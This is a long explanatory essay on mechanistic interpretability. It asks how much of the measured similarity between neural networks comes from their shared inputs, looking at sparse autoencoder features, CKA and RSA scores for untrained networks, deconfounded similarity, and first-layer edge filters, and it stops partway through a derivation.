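# How much similarity between neural networks comes from their shared inputs

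## Why must two models that read the same input look partly alike?

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes on a new list, called the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the output is right. An image network starts from pixels and a language model from pieces of text. When researchers train two networks separately, from different random starting weights or even with different designs, and compare their activations, the two often agree surprisingly well. Both networks may have found the same way of solving the problem. They may also agree because they received the same pictures or sentences, since any two machines given the same input will have something in common. Usually both explanations are partly true, so it matters how much of the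 agreement each one accounts for.

### Features, circuits and dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network computes, based on its weights and activations. Its basic unit is the feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines a feature as a single number computed from the input. In practice, a feature is either one neuron (one entry in a layer's list of numbers) or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, a small circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 connects a neuron that responds to cars with wheel detectors in the lower part of the neuron's field of view and window detectors in the upper part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,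 sets a stricter test for a feature, which requires that changing it also changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that approximates a list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This is written h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z gives the amount of each. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of 24,576 directions for activations only 768 numbers long. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. A researcher then names an entry of z by finding what the texts on which it is large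 have in common.

### What a language model starts from

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Bank" is typically a single token. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding words. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe used only this kind of vector. Google Research's *Open Sourcing BERT* points out that such systems give "bank" the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river".

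In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a plain sum. Write h(0) for the embedding, a(k) for what the attention part of layer k adds (attention moves information between positions) and m(k) for what its other part, the MLP, adds (this works on one position at a time). After L layers the stream holds

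h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

The term h(0) depends only on the current token, and it appears in the sum at every depth. So two models that read the same document both contain a component that repeats exactly when the token repeats, however differently the models were built. This component may not survive intact, though. Elhage and colleagues note that what one layer writes persists unless a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove things.

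### The argument of *Zoom In*

The universality hypothesis is the last of three claims that Olah and colleagues label speculative. It holds that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find decent support for the weak version and less for the strong one, which rests mostly on similarity scores that recent work has found fragile.

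*Zoom In* bases its argument for universality on the widely accepted finding that the first layer of an image network trained on natural photographs learns Gabor filters. These are small striped patches that respond to edges at a particular angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, as the essay argues, it would hardly be surprising if different networks formed the same ones there too. And if two networks have matching features in several layers, it would be natural for the weights between those features to match, which would give the networks matching circuits.

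Olah and colleagues called their evidence that different networks learn the same features "anecdotal". They had found a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks of different design and in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They left open whether these cases were typical or exceptional. They also suggested that the correlated neurons reported in earlier studies could reflect the photographs used, rather than neurons detecting the same feature. One network might have a detector for fur texture and another a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Across thousands of photographs, the two neurons would rise and fall together because dogs have fur. A photograph of a fur coat would activate only the fur detector, but the correlation would stay high in a test set with few such photographs.

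They think researchers could settle the matter by carefully characterising several features, showing that those features and not merely correlated ones form in many models, and then showing that the weights between them have the same structure. This standard is hard to meet even for toy problems. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues claimed that small networks trained on identical data had learned entirely different circuits for modular addition (add two numbers, keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed third). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes that interpretation and argues that universality may hold for this task.

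The weak step in *Zoom In* is its extrapolation from the first layer to deeper ones. First-layer filters receive raw pixels, so the statistics of photographs constrain them more directly than they constrain later layers. A deeper layer works on the output of the layers before it and has far more ways to differ. Agreement near the input may therefore have a cause that fades with depth, in which case it isn't evidence of agreement further in. The hypothesis that different networks learn similar features could still be right, but the Gabor filters in their first layers are not much evidence for it.

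Some of the similarity between language models may also come from their shared input. Wang and colleagues matched SAE features between a transformer and Mamba, a language model with a quite different design. The best-matched pairs were mostly simple features that fire on individual tokens, and more complex features matched less well.

### Three sources of similarity

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on each of two language models and finds a feature for "bank" in both. The two features fire at the same places in the same documents. What do the models have in common?

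Two models may look partly alike only because they read the same input. Even if neither model has been trained and every weight is random, each still has its own random vector for the token "bank" and looks it up every time the token appears. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) is typically about 0.04 in size, and even the closest of 50,000 others should stay below 0.2. A detector that measures activity along the "bank" vector therefore responds to "bank" and little else, so two such detectors, one in each model, will agree almost perfectly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in practice. Sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with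 randomised weights produced features that mostly fired on one token or a few.

Another source of similarity is the statistics of the training text, which even a very simple model can learn. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. The best such a model can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token. In larger models, the same direct path seems to help with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama". Any two models trained on ordinary English will make "account" more probable after "bank", and their embeddings will tend to place "bank" near "loan", because these words often appear together. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a periodic pattern in the number embeddings of many different language models, in classical word vectors, and in the raw counts of how often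 each number occurs in the training text, which involve no learning.

An untrained network controls well for the shared input but poorly for shared statistics of the training text, because it hasn't learned them. A similarity that disappears when the weights are random may therefore still reflect only simple statistics, such as word counts. Everything a language model learns from text is in some sense a statistic of text, so "simple" needs a definition. A workable rule is to call a statistic simple if it can be counted without a model, as token frequencies, neighbouring pairs and words that occur near each other can.

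Forced convergence is similarity that comes from models reading the same input, or from simple statistics of that input, without any shared deeper computation. It is most likely in near-input features, which can be computed from the raw token or pixels with little or no processing.

The remaining source is shared computation. To tell a river "bank" from a money "bank", a model has to bring information from other words to the position of "bank", because the token is identical in both cases. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) reports SAE features in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, that separate two senses of one token. When "space" meant the place where astronauts walk, the strongest feature pushed the output towards words such as "flight" and "gravity", while a different feature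 pushed it towards "Layout" and "occupied" when "space" meant the gap between someone's teeth. The separation improved from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched two small language models, Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, for attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that link an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. They used pairs such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". One head in the smaller model gave the clarifying word 76% of its attention on average. Disabling such heads made disambiguation worse, particularly in the smaller model. But the clarifying word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would also score well. When Rivière and Trott moved the clarifying word by adding a filler phrase such as "kind of", or changed its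 part of speech, several heads in the larger model were robust, but those in the smaller model were only partly so. A researcher could similarly mistake an n-gram feature, which fires on a particular short run of tokens such as "river bank", for a detector of the river sense of "bank", because the two would behave alike in many sentences.

Even if two models really do separate the senses of a word, they may not compute that separation in the same way. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed words like "bank" through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, three models from different developers. In all three, the vectors for the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. In GPT-2, the average cosine distance (0 for the same direction, 2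 for opposite ones) rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in the middle, then fell to 0.17 in late layers. Despite this shared pattern, the models responded differently when Scott and colleagues zeroed the activations of one layer at a time. GPT-2 lost nearly all of the separation when the zeroed layer was in the first half of the network, and Qwen did when it was anywhere up to about layer 30 of 64. Llama lost at most about 14%, whichever layer was zeroed, although the difference between its next-word predictions for the two uses almost disappeared.

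Zeroing a whole layer is a coarse test, and three models of such different sizes might depend on different layers while running the same algorithm. Also, in some of the sentences, such as "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue comes after the ambiguous word. A left-to-right model has not yet read the clue when it processes that word, so part of the measured separation must come from other differences in wording. Still, the study is enough to show that we can't assume two models separate the senses in the same way just because both separate them.

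### Why the source matters

Interpretability is slow work, and researchers do it on a few models in the hope of learning about many. Olah and colleagues write that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could catalogue features once, in a "periodic table of visual features", and recognise them everywhere. If it is mostly false, they say, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model might fail to generalise to others.

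The field has no settled rules for when a finding about one model should carry over to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which two circuits could count as the same: they do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Circuits can match in some of these ways but not others. Trott measured heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starts. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, but their position in the network varied much more.

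We can expect an explanation of how one model works to hold for another only where the two look alike because they share computation. Convergence forced by the shared input also carries over, but trivially. Any model with "bank" in its vocabulary will yield a "bank" detector, which a researcher could have predicted from the vocabulary list. But if one model has a circuit that uses "river" to settle the meaning of "bank", finding "bank" detectors in both models is no reason to expect that circuit in the other.

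## Why do untrained networks score as highly similar?

Untrained networks can be similar in whole layers as well as in single features such as the "bank" detector. The standard scores for comparing layers are often high for networks with random weights, and sometimes higher than for trained networks. A little algebra explains most of this. A random layer roughly preserves which inputs resemble each other, and the scores measure whether the same inputs resemble each other in both networks.

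### How the scores work

It's hard to compare two layers neuron by neuron, because neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another, and the layers may have different widths. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares inputs instead of neurons. A researcher feeds the same n inputs to both networks and, for each network, builds an n × n matrix recording how similar the chosen layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. The two matrices are the same size whatever the widths of the layers, so they're easy to compare.

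One layer's activations for n inputs form a matrix X with one row per input. The simplest similarity matrix is K = XXᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. RSA often uses distances between activations instead, and scores two networks by the rank correlation between their matrices, which depends only on the order of the entries.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare neural networks. First subtract from each neuron its average over the n inputs. Then, with Y for the other network's activations,

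CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. So CKA is the cosine similarity between two similarity matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. The numerator equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, so the score can't go below 0.

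Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity, and proved that a score unaffected by any such stretch would be the same for any two layers whose activations span as many dimensions as there are inputs, which would make it useless for wide layers.

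As a sanity check, they also trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starts, took each layer of one copy, and looked for the most similar layer in another. The correct match is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several methods based on canonical correlation. This is good evidence that CKA can rank layers by similarity, but it helps much less with interpreting a single score, such as 0.9.

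### What a random layer preserves

An untrained linear layer multiplies the input matrix X (n inputs, p numbers each) by a p × m matrix W whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. The output is XW, and its similarity matrix is XWWᵀXᵀ.

The only random part is WWᵀ. Each entry on its diagonal is a sum of m squares that average 1/m, so its expected value is 1. Each entry off the diagonal is a sum of products of independent numbers with mean 0, so its expected value is 0. Therefore the expected value of WWᵀ is the identity matrix, and

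E[XWWᵀXᵀ] = XXᵀ.

On average, then, the random layer's similarity matrix equals the input's. A second layer with different random weights has the same average. Neither layer has learned anything, but their similarity matrices both approximate the input's, so they also approximate each other.

How closely they do so depends on the width m. For Gaussian weights, working out the size of the random error gives an expected score of about

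m / (m + r + 1), where r = (sum of the diagonal of XXᵀ)² / ‖XXᵀ‖².

The quantity r is roughly the number of directions in which the inputs spread out. It is 1 if the inputs all lie along one line and n if they are all equally unlike each other. With r = 50, two random layers score about 0.56 if each has 64 neurons, about 0.94 with 768 neurons, and about 0.99 with 4,096.

Random layers would also become more similar as they get wider, which casts some doubt on one of the results in the 2019 paper. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks become more similar with width, with CKA approaching 1, and that early layers reach this plateau at smaller widths than later ones. They took this to mean that wider networks learn more similar representations. That may well be true, but some of the trend probably has nothing to do with learning.

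Real networks also apply a nonlinear function after each multiplication. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. After a wide random layer with ReLU, two inputs at an angle θ have cosine similarity (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. Perpendicular inputs start with a cosine of 0, which rises to about 0.32 after one such layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep random network therefore applies a fixed function to the input's similarity matrix, and this function is the same for every wide network of the same design, whatever its random weights. As a result, untrained networks can remain similar to each other at depths where their similarity matrices no longer look much like the input's.

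To see what this does to a score, suppose the input's similarity matrix accounts for 80% of the squared norm of each network's matrix, and that the remainders have nothing to do with the input or with each other. (Ignore the centering step for simplicity.) Scale everything to length 1, and write U for the input's matrix and R₁ and R₂ for the remainders:

K₁ = √0.8 U + √0.2 R₁ and K₂ = √0.8 U + √0.2 R₂.

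Multiplying these out gives a score of 0.8 + 0.2⟨R₁, R₂⟩. The remainders are unrelated, so ⟨R₁, R₂⟩ is 0 and the two networks score 0.8, even though everything they add to the input is different. If everything they added were identical, they would score 1, so the range from no shared computation to complete agreement takes up only the top fifth of the scale.

More generally, if the input's share is s and the remainders have similarity c, the score is s + (1 − s)c. A pair of networks with s = 0.5 and c = 0.6 also scores 0.8. We can't use the score alone to distinguish this pair, which shares a lot of what it computes, from the earlier pair, which shares none.

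### Subtracting the input

Kornblith and colleagues had plotted CKA between untrained networks in an appendix, but Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) were the first to state the problem fully, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They describe the input's similarity matrix as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related.

Their opening example uses ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and 20 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They made two random networks by adding large independent noise to every parameter of a trained ResNet. The trained pair was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In the first layer, the random pair had a CKA of 0.99 and the trained pair only 0.95, although one would expect fine-tuning to leave the low-level features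 mostly unchanged.

The fix is to estimate how much of each network's similarity matrix the input can explain, and subtract it:

1. Compute the input's similarity matrix K⁰ from the raw pixels, using the same measure as inside the networks.
2. For each network, find the multiple of K⁰ that comes closest to the layer's matrix K. Ordinary regression gives α = ⟨K⁰, K⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩.
3. Subtract it, leaving the remainder dK = K − αK⁰.
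4. Repair the remainder so that it is a valid similarity matrix.
5. Compute CKA between the two repaired remainders.

CKA requires matrices of dot products, which are positive semidefinite, meaning they have no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting one such matrix from another can produce negative eigenvalues, so Cui and colleagues delete these and rescale what is left. They skip this step in their version for RSA, since a rank correlation works on any matrix.

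After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the correct order. Putting these numbers into the formula above gives an input share of about 98% for the random pair and 82% for the trained pair. These shares are rough estimates because the formula doesn't account for the centering or the repair.

The remaining 0.43 shouldn't be taken as evidence that the random networks share something deeper. The repair makes both remainders positive semidefinite, and the inner product of two such matrices is never negative, so even unrelated remainders score above zero. If the remainders are pure symmetric noise, their eigenvalues follow a semicircle. Setting the negative ones to zero leaves a mean of about 0.424 and a mean square of 0.5 (in suitable units), which gives a score of 0.424²/0.5, or about 0.36. Also, step 2 removes only a multiple of K⁰, but the similarities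 in a ReLU layer depend nonlinearly on those of the input, so some of the remainder still comes from the input.

Cui and colleagues then tested whether the correction helps distinguish trained networks from random ones. They trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared each with the ResNet trained on ImageNet. They also measured the similarity between pairs drawn from 50 random ResNets, made by either adding large noise to the trained weights or shuffling the weights within each layer. They counted a trained pair as detected if its score was above the 95% range for random pairs. The percentages detected in each of the network's eight blocks are listed below, with the noise version first and the shuffled version second.

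| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 18 / 88 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 8 |
| 4 | 0 / 28 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The correction clearly helps in blocks 3 and 4 but fails almost completely from block 5 onwards. In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random ones.

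Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes of object, so the deep layers of the two trained networks may actually differ. Alternatively, simple subtraction may not remove the input's effect on deep layers. They tested whether adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities improved the regression, and found little gain. But they ran this test on a trained ResNet, whereas the baseline scores come from random ones, where the ReLU calculation suggests that the curvature builds up with every layer.

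Another option is to subtract the previous layer's similarity matrix instead of the input's. In block 5 this raised detection from 4% to 78% against shuffled networks, but in block 4 it lowered detection from 100% to 42% against noisy ones. This subtraction also removes whatever the two networks had in common in all earlier layers, including anything they had both learned.

The correction seems most useful for comparing scores across different sets of inputs. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original model when its language was more similar to English. Ordinary CKA gave the opposite result, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between language similarity and model similarity, while corrected CKA gave 0.92. When they used the scores to predict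 which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

### Fourteen untrained language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report the same reversal in language models. They compared 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The mean CKA over all 91 pairs of models was 0.864 for randomly initialised versions and 0.612 for trained ones.

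Untrained models also scored as more similar than trained ones on a second measure. Usama and Chang counted how many of each problem's five nearest neighbours two models had in common. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones.

They conclude that much of the similarity between language models is "architectural rather than learned", and that training makes models less similar. "Rather than learned" seems right, at least for the untrained score, since random weights have learned nothing. "Architectural" is more doubtful, because all the untrained models were also given the same 800 problems. An architecture can't by itself determine that problem 17 resembles problem 203 more than problem 512. That information has to come from the problems, and the architecture affects how much of it is preserved and in what form.

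An untrained transformer probably preserves similarity between prompts by averaging their token vectors. With random weights, attention typically spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so each position receives roughly an average of their vectors. Prompts that share many words then get similar averages. Problems from one benchmark tend to share vocabulary and layout, so the division into four benchmarks could by itself give all the models rather similar matrices, even though their tokenizers differ.

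One could test this by shuffling the order of the problems for one of the two models. This doesn't change either architecture but breaks the correspondence between their inputs, so any drop in the score must be due to the shared input. Usama and Chang don't report such a control for their untrained models.

Even a shuffled pair would score above zero, because CKA is biased. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA rises towards 1 for unrelated random matrices when the layers have many more neurons than there are inputs. They quote an approximation that, for n inputs and two layers of width m, comes to m / (m + n + 1). This is the earlier random-layer formula with r = n, the case where all the inputs are equally unlike each other. The two networks' similarity matrices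 then match only in their large diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself.

With 800 problems, the bias could be large. Several of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activations 4,096 numbers long, and two unrelated sets of random activations of that size would score about 0.84. At 2,048 numbers, they would score 0.72. Centering the activations, which Usama and Chang say reduces the bias, is already part of CKA and doesn't remove the diagonal. A debiased version of CKA does remove it, and in tests by Murphy and colleagues its score stayed at zero for random matrices of every width. Debiasing can't replace the correction for the input, though, because it would leave in any similarity that comes from some prompts resembling others.

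The nearest-neighbour result shows that untrained models agree about which problems are alike, so their similarity isn't all bias. Their nearest neighbours had an overlap of 0.592, whereas two models with unrelated neighbours would share about 5 in 799 of them, an overlap of 0.006. We can't say how much of the 0.864 reflects this agreement.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a related problem in the evidence for the hypothesis that models become more alike as they grow. Similarity scores rise with network width and with the number of layers researchers search for the best match. After correcting for both effects, they found little evidence that overall similarity structure converges, though agreement about close neighbours remained significant.

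### The zero at the embedding layer

Usama and Chang also measured CKA at different depths of the trained models. It was 0.000 at the embedding layer, 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep layers. They attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies, and the rise to learned transformations.

Models with different vocabularies would still score above zero. Suppose half the problems ended in a question mark and half in a full stop, and we compared embeddings at this last token. Each model has its own vector for each mark, but within each model, all problems ending in the same mark share a vector. After centering, the models' similarity matrices would be identical up to scale, and CKA would be exactly 1. If no two problems ended in the same token, the bias just described would keep the score far above zero.

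The likely explanation is that Usama and Chang read the activations at the last token of the input. Prompts for instruction-tuned models usually end with fixed text, such as a marker that opens the model's turn. If all 800 prompts ended in the same token, every problem would have the same embedding at that position. Subtracting the average would then leave only zeros, and CKA would be 0 divided by 0, which programs commonly report as 0. Usama and Chang don't give their prompt template or say what the last token was, so this is an inference, but it's hard to see what else would produce 0.000. Their code is public, so somebody could check.

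If the inference is right, we can't use the zero to judge whether embeddings make models similar, and the rise to 0.944 doesn't show that learning is responsible. When the last token is always the same, any difference between problems at that position must come from earlier tokens through attention. Random attention can also carry these differences, as the untrained models' overlapping neighbours show.

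It would also mean that the study leaves out the most obvious kind of forced convergence, because the current token's embedding, carried in the residual stream, would be the same for every problem and centering would subtract it. At ordinary positions, where the token varies between texts, models would probably look more alike than they do in this study.

### Whether training drives models apart

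Whether training makes models less similar depends on which layers are compared. The trained models' middle layers scored 0.944, higher than the 0.864 for untrained models, and Usama and Chang don't say which layers went into the 0.864 or the 0.612. They also split each trained model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. So a lower overall score for trained models could come mostly from their late layers, where they prepare different outputs.

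Usama and Chang's most surprising result is that the trained models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. But these are two different sets of inputs, and the XLM-RoBERTa example shows that comparing uncorrected scores across sets can be misleading. The gap also varied by subject. It was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for common misconceptions, and close to zero for everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, and CKA was 0.122 higher on the easy problems.

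The mechanism Usama and Chang propose fits forced convergence quite well. In the six models they examined, attention was more evenly spread on harder problems. A model that spreads its attention evenly comes close to averaging the prompt, as an untrained transformer does. On this account, the models agree on hard problems because they add less of their own to the input. The evidence is a moderate correlation (around 0.43), and Usama and Chang acknowledge that it doesn't establish a cause.

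Trained networks can score lower than untrained ones and still share something they have learned. Training can replace the similarity structure that a network inherits from its input with a different one that other trained networks also acquire. Image networks seem to do this. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different sets of photographs had similar early layers, while trained and untrained networks were much less alike.

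*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found the same near the networks' output. They took the similarity matrices of 162 image models for 22,248 photographs, split each matrix into 50 components, and measured how consistently each component reappeared in the other models. The best components of trained models scored up to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means chance. Raw pixels, random noise and untrained networks all scored near the bottom, so most of what the trained models shared at that depth did not come from the pixels.

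For language models, the corresponding test would compare trained networks with untrained ones on the same prompts. Usama and Chang compared trained models only with each other, and did the same for untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the trained models' score of 0.612 was already present before training.

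## Why do image networks learn the same edge filters in their first layer?

Networks trained to classify photographs usually develop the same two kinds of filter in their first layer, edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors, whatever their design and starting weights. Random weights can't produce this similarity. The argument for universality in *Zoom In* starts from it. But in the 1990s, researchers got very similar edge filters from small pieces of photographs without any recognition task. More recent experiments suggest that networks learn part of this structure even when the labels are random.

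### Stripes and colours

A first-layer filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps 7 pixels square, with separate weights for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds the results, so the output is large where the image resembles the filter.

A Gabor filter is a wave that fades away from its centre. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is

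G(x, y) = A exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ)/ℓ − φ).

Here A is the overall strength, σ controls how quickly the wave fades, θ is its angle, ℓ is the distance between stripes, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. With φ = π/2, the weights are positive on one side of the centre and negative on the other. On an evenly lit wall the two sides cancel and the output is zero. Where the wall meets a dark door frame at the filter's angle, one side outweighs the other and the output is large. If light and dark swap places, the output is large but negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. This is probably why trained networks that contain a Gabor filter often contain its exact negative too. Colour-contrast filters work in a similar way, for example with positive weights for blue and negative ones for yellow.

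Edge filters are very common in networks trained on large photographs, but they don't always appear. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) examined small networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The networks' first layers contained patches of opposing colours rather than stripes. Filters from ordinary training averaged 1.99 on a score for how strongly one frequency dominates a filter, and filters with random weights averaged 1.73, with a spread of about 0.5 in each case.

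### Edge filters without a task

Some cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place and angle, much as Gabor filters do. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) examined whether the statistics of natural scenes could explain this. It represented each image patch as a weighted sum of patterns, and adjusted the patterns so that the sum was accurate and most weights were close to zero. This is essentially the objective of a sparse autoencoder, applied to pixels instead of a model's activations.

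Olshausen and Field (1996) learned a dictionary of 192 patterns from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of the American northwest. Nearly all the patterns became small, striped and specific to one scale. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the receptive fields of cells in visual cortex are about twice as long as they are wide. Edges suit a sparse code, which describes each image with only a few patterns, because one edge-shaped pattern can describe an edge that would otherwise take a combination of many waves.

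Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding filters whose outputs are as statistically independent of each other as possible. They applied it to 17,595 greyscale patches of four scenes with trees and leaves and obtained 144 filters, many of them localised edge detectors. The filters' outputs were close to zero for most patches and occasionally very large.

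Neither method had labels, objects to recognise or later layers to supply with features, so none of these is needed to get edge filters.

### Measuring a whole layer

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured how closely the first layers of different networks agree. They compared how sensitive each layer as a whole is to different patterns, rather than matching filters one by one.

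They took patches of the training images, the same size as the filters, and computed their principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. These are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the patches vary along them. For photographs they are roughly waves. Slow changes in brightness come first because they account for most of the variance, and fine variation from pixel to pixel comes last. For a layer with K filters w₁ to w_K, the energy profile is the list of numbers e_i given by

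e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)².

So e_i is the layer's typical sensitivity to the i-th component. A 3×3 filter with three colours has 27 weights, so the profile has 27 entries. Chowers and Weiss scored the similarity of two layers by the correlation between their profiles. An untrained layer has a nearly flat profile, while trained layers are most sensitive to intermediate frequencies.

The correlations below are for VGG11, a standard image classifier, trained on the two CIFAR collections or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

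| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

These correlations are high, but two smooth curves that both peak in the middle will correlate well even if they differ in detail. VGG and ResNet agree noticeably less with each other than copies of VGG do.

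A network trained on random labels has a profile that closely resembles that of a network trained on the true labels. With random labels, the network can only memorise which image has which label, so training doesn't favour features that are good for recognising objects. The resemblance is therefore evidence against the explanation that networks favour intermediate frequencies because these are the most useful for recognition. That explanation relies on the fact that slow changes in brightness often come from the lighting, and the finest detail is often noise.

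Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the later layers. This barely changed the training or validation accuracy of deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10. The gap between networks with a frozen first layer and fully trained ones shrank as the networks got deeper. Later layers can make up for random filters, so the shared profile isn't necessary for good performance.

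This is less surprising given that the first layer of these networks had 64 filters and each patch has only 27 numbers. Sixty-four random filters almost certainly retain all the information in the patch for later layers to use. A filter 7 pixels square covers 147 numbers, so 64 such filters would keep fewer than half of the possible directions. Freezing might well reduce accuracy more in networks with these larger filters, which are also the ones where Gabor filters are easiest to see.

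### Where the profile comes from

Chowers and Weiss explain the profile using a much simpler network, with one layer of filters and no nonlinear function. The network averages each filter's output over the image and adds up the averages to make its prediction. Gradient descent trains this network by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error.

In such a network, each principal component evolves on its own. Write v_i(t) for the average filter's weight along component i after t steps, λ_i² for the variance of the patches along that component, η for the step size, and b_i for the average product of an image's label and its patches' value on component i. Leaving out constant factors, each step gives

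v_i(t) = (1 − ηλ_i²) v_i(t − 1) + η b_i.

Starting from zero and adding up the steps gives

v_i(t) = b_i [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i².

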